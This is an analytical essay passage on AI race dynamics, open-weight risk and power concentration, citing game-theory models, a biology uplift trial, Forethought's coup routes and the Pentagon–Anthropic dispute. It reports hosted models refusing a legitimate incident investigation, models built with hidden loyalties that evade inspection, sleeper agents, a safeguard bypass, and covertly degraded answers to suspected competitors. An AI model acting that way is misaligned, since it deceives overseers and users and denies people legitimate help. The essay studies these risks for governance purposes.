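The curse arises even among people who share the same goals, and competition adds a motive to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

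A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with n teams this added risk is ε/n. The gain and the added risk are equal at s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 50% when there are two teams and 20% when there are five.

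Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The most capable team wins in all three versions, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so the safety the teams give up does not change who wins.

The probabilities of disaster below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 0.5. The largest possible advantage in capability is worth as much as dropping all precautions at μ = 1, and five times as much at μ = 5.

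| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are fewer.

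Knowing more about rivals can also be dangerous if the slightest lead guarantees victory, because two teams that find themselves nearly level will both cut precautions. In that case, regulators who want developers to disclose their progress could make the race riskier. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, traces the danger to this assumption by adding luck to a race between two developers. Once the outcome was uncertain enough, public knowledge of capabilities usually made the race safer than private knowledge did, because all but closely matched rivals invested more in safety.

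Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race then became more dangerous, partly because each developer relied on the other's precautions and partly because the developer that was behind took fewer precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence of the second effect in people. In a two-player game, people chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and falling behind led them to take more risks. The risk in the game fell on the player who took it, so the experiment shows little about how people treat a danger to everyone.

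If the winner of the race could dominate everyone else, as pluralists fear, losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. That would increase enmity between the teams and give each of them reason to take more risks. Assuring the losers a share in the benefits and protection from the winner should therefore make the race safer, even if the number of developers stays the same.

### What a common rule would change

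In most later economic models, more developers mean more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

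In the same model, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they put part of the increase into safety. A government that first cut the number of firms and then sharply restricted the remaining firms' access to chips could therefore undo some of the benefit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of developers matters compared with a rule that binds them all. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Faster progress improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer would destroy what all of them have built, but with three developers, each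 takes account of only a third of the extra danger it creates.

Gan expresses the result as a hurdle, the minimum reduction in total hazard that a developer requires before accepting one more month of delay. Total hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ (kappa) measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Under a rule that sets the same pace for everyone, nobody can win the prize by hurrying and all of the danger counts, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25% a month.

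| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of κ that would make three developers spend half their compute on capability research, so the results are not forecasts. The differences between cases are more useful than the risk levels themselves. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to one rule lowers it by 69. In the main version of the model, a sole developer would choose the same slow pace as the common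 rule, but only if it judged the danger correctly, so the problem of the careless leader applies here too.

Gan also finds an argument for openness. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. He warns that real publication falls short of this ideal, because developers release findings late, keep some of them private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading them. Open-weight releases fall further short, since a company can publish a finished model while keeping its methods for the next one secret.

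*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms might slow down without government intervention. In its model, a safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn more, and both firms face a risk of disaster once the leader's capability exceeds it. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that has gone too far pauses until either the safety threshold or its rival catches up. In between, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them, because that firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

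Many developers under a common rule might therefore be safer than a few without one, but it is difficult to make the rule cover everyone. Gan finds that when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a rule that leaves out a strong foreign developer would lose much of its effect. An advocate of governability can reasonably argue that five developers are easier to bring under one rule than fifty, but this supports having few developers only where such a rule exists and is enforced.

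### Users and marginal risk

As Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, people who download a model's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it in the way its developer can. Downloading the weights therefore does not make someone a frontier developer. The risk from users is mainly that some of them will do harm deliberately. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of users, times the share who attempt an attack, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one user in a million attempts an attack, 100 million users include 100 attackers. But many of those 100 would have tried without AI. Wider access also helps those who protect the targets, which may lower the chance of success.

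Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring the difference that a release makes. They call this marginal risk, the extent to which an open-weight model increases deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

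1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that a release would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Criminals sent fraudulent emails, for example, long before language models existed, and mail providers already filter them. An analyst would have to show that an open-weight model produces emails that deceive more people or get past more filters, not just that it can write a convincing one, and then ask whether better filters could offset the increase.

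Kapoor and colleagues applied the method in March 2024 and found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, including automated searches for software flaws. They expected this to change as models and defences developed. Their finding is now old, and the models it covered could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

The estimated risk of a release also depends on the baseline. If a regulator compares each new open-weight model only with those already available, every release may seem harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% will together multiply it by about 2.6. Comparison with closed models can also understate risk, because an open-weight model that complies gives an attacker more help than a hosted model that could help but refuses. A regulator could avoid both problems by also measuring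 every model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022.

### Attack and defence

Whether wide access to AI makes people safer depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that societies should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, better air filtration and early detection of epidemics. Where defence is strong, he argued, people can have both safety and freedom because they do not need a powerful central authority to protect them. But someone has to build these defences, and publishing a model does not do that by itself.

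Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading will be hard to enforce and will leave society dependent on a few points of failure. A model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request, since a persuasive email may be advertising or fraud depending on who receives it and why. They would put most of the protection in mail filters, secure software and other defences close to the target.

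The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further and treats broad access as a source of safety. He contrasts a "singleton" world, in which one supremely powerful AI keeps people safe, with a "plural" world, in which almost everyone has a capable model. He admits that the plural world would suffer accidents and misuse, but he thinks the past century provides much stronger evidence for the dangers of concentrated power than anyone has for the dangers of runaway AI. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access. His contrast omits a middle option, a moderate number of developers under common rules. His historical evidence also includes few technologies that would let one person kill on the scale of a war.

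Amodei uses biology as an example of why broad access may not favour defenders. He fears "a strong attacker-defender asymmetry" there, according to The Indian Express. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well.

A software company that learns of a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within days, although many owners will be slow to install it. A vaccine takes longer because it needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Giving everyone the same model at the same time does not help defenders who need years to use what they learn from it.

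Buterin's answer would be to build biological defences in advance. Clean indoor air, for example, protects people against a new virus before anyone has identified it. This is a good answer if the defences are in place before the dangerous models are. It supports publishing models freely once those defences exist much more than it supports publishing them now. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also strongest for fraud and computer security, where defenders already have filters and patches to improve.

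### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The best evidence that open-weight models help defenders comes from Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's investigators first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

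Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Investigators used it to work out the sequence of events and identify the stolen credentials in hours, which would normally have taken days. The logs and the credentials in them never left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of model attracted more attention than the attack.

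Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The episode shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, when there is no time to negotiate an exception. It is much weaker evidence for publishing every model. The attackers used a closed developer's systems, so the case does not show how much an open-weight model would have helped them. A hosted model with special access for verified investigators might have done the same analysis, although Hugging Face would then have had to send its logs to another company. Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a capable model and have it running on their own machines before an attack.

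### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test for biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

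The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also reached more of the intermediate steps. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

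The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect on the main measure. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

This trial comes close to measuring marginal risk, because the comparison group had the internet and switching off the classifiers made the models more like open-weight ones. The results are reassuring about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old, and a test of current ones might have a different result. The trial also does not show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked. There are far fewer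 trained biologists than novices, so for biology the number of skilled users with access to an unrestricted model may matter more than the total number of users.

### Waiting for a first limited harm

Alexander accepts that open-weight models will probably become too dangerous to permit, but he advises against campaigning for a ban now. He thinks people resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly, often too strongly, once one has happened. Safety advocates should therefore use their political influence to push for early action only where the first visible harm would come too late to act on. A superintelligent AI that meant to seize power would hide its intentions, so society has to prepare for that in advance. Criminals with open-weight models, however, would reveal the danger through smaller attacks, and governments would respond long before hacking destroyed the internet.

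He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the incidents he looked at was zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that somebody will then kill two people instead of one, and that governments will panic and ban the models.

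This works only if harm grows gradually and attacks are frequent enough to reveal the growth. Alexander acknowledges that the strongest objection to his view is that the second condition may not hold. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If somebody makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every two years on average, and effectiveness doubles every six months, there is an 11% chance that no attempt occurs during the whole increase. If effectiveness doubles every two months, the chance is 47%. Four attempts a year would reduce both figures to less than 1%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common, which would make the second condition more likely to hold.

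The first condition is harder to meet for contagious diseases. Anthrax kills the people exposed to it and does not spread far beyond them, so a slightly better attack has slightly more victims. A virus that passes easily from person to person may infect almost nobody or start a pandemic. A small improvement by the attacker could make the difference, so even the first successful attack might not be limited.

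A government also has to recognise that AI contributed to an attack and respond effectively. A ban after the first harm could stop further releases, but it would not remove the copies people already had. Waiting for harm before restricting models is reasonable for most hacking, because attacks happen every day and defenders can repair much of the damage. For models that could help someone make a pandemic virus, the first evidence of misuse may be a pandemic, so governments need to test for that ability before anyone publishes the weights.

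## How control of AI by a few can become lasting power

Keeping a dangerous model from the public still leaves it with its developer and perhaps a government. Pluralists fear power concentration, in which a few actors can impose their will and others can no longer check or remove them. Wealth or a large market share is not enough for that, because even very rich owners and very strong rulers have always depended on other people.

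### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The army would not fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, a general strike cut off the city's transport, water and power, and he gave up after four days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and that all of them can refuse. The soldiers matter most at the start. A coup can succeed with a few battalions if they keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

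AI that could do all this work would remove the check. If Kapp could have run the ministries, the power stations and the army with AI that followed his orders, the strike would have done him little harm. He could also have discarded his supporters afterwards, which is why Forethought thinks a ruler of this kind might hold power indefinitely.

Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No current system comes close to this. If such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. The argument that follows depends on AI reaching both this level of capability and this level of efficiency, which are demanding conditions.

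### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's first route requires no secrecy. An institution replaces its staff with AI systems trained to obey its leader, a trait Forethought calls singular loyalty. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. For example, during a crisis, an army might hurriedly buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, when nobody has settled which takes priority if the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

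Armies and courts would examine such systems closely, and Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow the law. But an instruction to obey the law does not specify who decides what is lawful during a constitutional crisis. A leader with good AI advisers could also prepare a legal justification that the robots would accept, given their training.

The second route relies on hidden loyalty. A system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. The executive has AI researchers build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then passes it to the next, until a model with that loyalty runs military equipment. An army that inspects only the finished product may be too late, because by then the systems could try hard to pass its tests.

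Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until particular conditions arise. Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a leading model would take so much technical work that an employee would probably notice. Employees therefore provide the protection that Berlin's civil servants did, and automating AI research would remove it. Better detection might replace it, but outside auditors would struggle if the developer's AI were much stronger than theirs.

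The third route is exclusive access to decisive capabilities, and it can work even if the army uses no AI. A small group might use AI to design and produce new weapons without employing workers who could expose the plan. If the army does have autonomous weapons, the group might take them over by hacking. It might also use AI to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and look for weaknesses in a constitution.

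Forethought expected access to narrow in two ways. Rising training costs and government mergers would reduce the number of leading developers, and within each company safety restrictions and automation would leave fewer people able to use the best models. By late 2026 the evidence supported the second prediction more than the first. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a group of key partners, and in June the US government began approving who could use it. The number of leading developers has not clearly fallen. In April 2025 Forethought counted three companies that had ever led a difficult science benchmark. In November 2026 five American companies were prominent enough for nonprofits to sue them over frontier development, and the Chinese company Moonshot had come close to the leaders with Kimi K3.

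According to Forethought, having several developers would lower the risk of a coup, but the risk would still be serious. A head of state might gain control of several companies' systems at once, and the first route needs only one supplier whose robots the army has already bought.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises its argument that economies, states and cultures currently need human labour, thought and consent. If AI gradually supplies all three, strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose much of their force.

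For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to work, whatever its leaders think of them. If most of its revenue came from taxes on a few companies' data centres, it would have more reason to please those companies. Elections could continue under the same laws, but a party would have more to lose by disappointing the companies than by disappointing voters.

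Political institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remained one after the oil money arrived. But Norway still needs its citizens to teach, police, build and defend the country, so its experience is only partly reassuring about a state where AI does all of this work.

Having many AI developers would do little to prevent this gradual disempowerment, though it would be a better safeguard against a coup. AI systems from a hundred competing developers could replace workers as quickly as those from one, and competition might push employers to automate faster. The outcome would depend more on who owned the systems and whether the public kept control over the income from them.

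### How a lead could widen itself

A developer with a small lead might turn it into a decisive one by using AI to do AI research. Better models would speed up the research, which would produce still better models. Forethought argues that the first developer to automate its research could quickly move far beyond its competitors.

One developer's lead over another can stay the same length in time while the imbalance of power between them grows. Suppose that one developer is six months ahead and that automation makes research ten times as fast. The leader automates first and, in the six months before its rival does the same, makes as much progress as would previously have taken five years. If both then continue at the new speed, the rival still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, but the difference between their best models at any given moment is ten times as large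 as before.

The speed-up may be much smaller. Researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments, which need compute as well as ideas. If waiting takes up half of a project, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double its speed. The leader also has to stop rivals from catching up by copying its methods or distilling its models.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees in July, warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research. The signatories can see work that outsiders cannot, but their warning is not a measurement. Kimi K3 is evidence that no developer had an unbeatable lead that month, because this downloadable model was so close behind the leader. Automated research could still produce such a lead later. Companies' figures on how much of their research AI performs would not settle the matter, since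 a developer can automate much of its work without pulling away from rivals doing the same.

A leader can also protect its position by more ordinary means, such as buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Konwinski gives a small example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could give worse answers, without telling them, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski has a cause to promote, since he wants public and philanthropic money to support an open research commons, but he is right that the operator of a hosted model can quietly hold back other people's research.

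### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The qualities that make an AI operator governable also make it useful to a government for any purpose. A government that can identify an AI company, give it orders and punish it for disobedience can use those powers to prevent a biological attack or to watch its political opponents. In 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make a leading developer drop its restrictions on government use of its models.

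Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, it wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the department would sign only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to stop using Anthropic's models and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for US adversaries.

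Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence requires. Days later he designated the company a security risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that federal judge Rita Lin later pointed out the contradiction between treating Anthropic as essential to national security and treating it as a threat to it.

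On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The designation required military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with the company, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position on the two uses, and that Hegseth had no authority to control what contractors did outside their military work. In an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, leaders in national security, business and technology called the designation a misuse of a power meant for companies beholden to foreign adversaries.

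Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, saying that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given the company no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems.

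The other case concerned a parallel designation under a different rule. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the rule concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department could therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

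Anthropic kept its restrictions, which shows that an operator can refuse a government, much as Berlin's civil servants did. It could turn to independent courts, and the first acted within a month. But its refusal could not prevent the uses it objected to, because the department could buy from another company that accepted the department's terms. Claude also stayed in service for a time, and The Week cites a *Washington Post* report that the armed forces were still using it in their bombing campaign in Iran.

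The comparison with civil servants who refuse to serve a coup is also imperfect, because Anthropic was refusing uses that might be legal. An elected government can fairly ask why a private company should be able to veto them. Anthropic said that operational decisions belong to the military and that it objected only to two broad areas of use. Konwinski's warning about AI companies in general, that "good intentions are not a governance system", applies here even if one agrees with both restrictions.

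The appeals court's reasoning makes one protection against coups harder to adopt. Forethought recommends that developers train their models not to assist a coup and write similar rules into government contracts. A department could now cite such a built-in refusal as a reason to exclude the supplier. But the judges' concern overlaps with Forethought's second route. A company that can train a model to refuse to assist a coup could also train it to serve the company's chief executive, and a buyer may be unable to tell which it has done.

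### Why the government suspended Fable

The Pentagon had acted as a dissatisfied customer. The Commerce Department used power more directly in June, when its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off everyone's access to both products.

The government gave Anthropic no specific explanation of the security concern in its letter. CNN later provided part of the explanation, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). A company that CNN identified as Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards that supposedly gave users the abilities of the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

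The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. They call the order the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations and note that it raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully govern access to a model.

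The administration issued the order in a private letter that gave no details, while it was fighting Anthropic in court. Concern about Fable's safeguards may have been the whole reason for the order, but customers and competitors could not tell whether it was a precaution or a punishment. OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request, said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

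### Counting the counterweights

Pluralists want rivals who could stop a company or government from seizing power. Having more rivals might make a power grab much less likely to succeed. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of failing to stop it. The probability that all k rivals fail is then (1/2)^k, which is 50% for one rival and about 6% for four. The 50% chance of failure is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one.

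The rivals' independence matters as much as their number. They might collude, depend on the same cloud company or receive orders from the same government. The middle column of the table below shows what happens if the rivals act as one in half of all cases, so that they all succeed or all fail. The last column shows what happens if they are independent but the leader is so far ahead that each rival fails nine times out of ten.

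| Rivals | Independent, each fails half the time | Act as one body in half of all cases | Independent but far behind, each fails 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 28% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 25% | 43% |

When the rivals sometimes act together, the probability that all of them fail never drops below 25%, however many there are. If they colluded in the power grab in half of all cases, that probability would never drop below 50%. Four American companies under one president may therefore protect less well against that president than two companies in different countries, although the four might still restrain one another.

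When the danger comes from a buyer who wants an obedient system, having more suppliers makes it more likely that the buyer will find one willing to provide it. If four companies each independently have a 50% chance of agreeing, the probability that at least one agrees is 94%. The unilateralist's curse works in the same way. If there is only one supplier, its refusal blocks the buyer completely, but if it agrees, there are no competitors to resist. Extra companies therefore help to resist a power grab already under way, but also make it easier to find an accomplice beforehand.

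### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk how severe 24 kinds of harm might become by 2030. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before and once assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective precautions.

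The experts' mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation was 18% if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With precautions, it fell by about two-fifths, to 11%. The estimate for competitive dynamics, or unsafe racing between developers, fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

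These figures don't estimate the chance of a coup. The study's category combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a respondent could have been thinking mainly of inequality. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. An authoritarian takeover that caused democratic institutions to break down counted only as "severe", one level lower. The 18% therefore leaves out some of the outcomes that Forethought fears and includes others largely unrelated to them.

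Only 80 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in power centralisation. People who specialise in a danger may also overestimate it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do. The confidence interval measures how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not any bias they share. The study is good evidence that specialists take concentrated power about as seriously as weapons and cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence that the true probability is near 18%.

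### Short leads and many rivals

Sceptics doubt that any developer will stay far enough ahead to dominate the others. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. He notes that in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. He adds that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because later stages of training had become more productive. If good methods spread and costs fall, a would-be ruler will face many rivals with comparable systems.

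Grogan's paper is a single-author preprint, and it claims more than its evidence supports. It describes leading AI companies' valuations as inflated and collapsing, yet Anthropic's rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by June. Investors may be wrong, but they evidently expect some advantage to last. Grogan's evidence that competitors catch up is stronger, and it counts especially against Forethought's third route, which requires a small group to be far ahead of everyone else.

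A short lead may also end before the leader can use it. Designing a weapon on a computer takes less time than building the factories to produce it, and a rival that catches up during construction can respond. But a hidden loyalty built into military systems would remain after rivals caught up, as would a change to a country's election law. Sceptics therefore have to show that the leader will not have time to do anything irreversible, which is harder than showing that others eventually catch up.

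Open-weight models supply many of the rivals that sceptics count on, but they also weaken operators' check on governments. Grogan notes that a government holding a model's weights can use it without depending on a supplier's policies, which he sees as an advantage for the state. An open-weight model would have removed the Pentagon's need to negotiate with Anthropic, since an army that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can retrain it to drop any restriction its developer built in.

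## How long a capability stays with a few developers

The most capable models usually stay closed for some months, during which outsiders, including armies, cannot download them. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. During the lag, an authority can control the capability through the few operators that have it, but those operators also have exclusive access to it. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag between two and seven months. Exclusive access would last far longer if everyone else had to train their own models.

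### The falling cost of training

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year because chip makers sell more computing power per dollar and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training software to recognise objects in photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

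"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of falling training costs. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, every developer, including the one that spends the most, can reach a higher level on the same budget. Suppose that models can find serious software flaws once they pass a certain level. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows as costs fall, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the biggest spender has models with abilities that nobody else's have, so a capability can spread widely while the leader stays ahead.

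A developer's lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Once software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, further spending barely improved accuracy, and others caught up. The lead grows if the leader increases its spending faster than others or keeps its best algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

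Falling costs let poorer developers reach the leader's present level of capability, but this takes years. Common estimates for language models are that each year hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 1.7 years to reach the leader's present level, and one with a thousandth would need about five. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a similar projection of a thousandfold fall in cost within five years. He adds that leading models might speed this up by automating the search for better algorithms, although smaller developers would benefit only if those algorithms became public or leaked.

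### Copying a finished model

Copying a model is much faster than training one. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use them without paying anything to produce them. A thief who steals the weights also avoids that cost, and Pilz and colleagues expect the thief to be a competitor, a state or a major terrorist group. A stolen model may be harder to plan for than a published one, because the public may never learn that somebody else has it.

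Operators can make distillation harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026. Developers also hide the reasoning their models write before answering, which leaves imitators less to learn from. Many observers credit distillation for much of Chinese developers' recent progress, but several of those companies dispute this.

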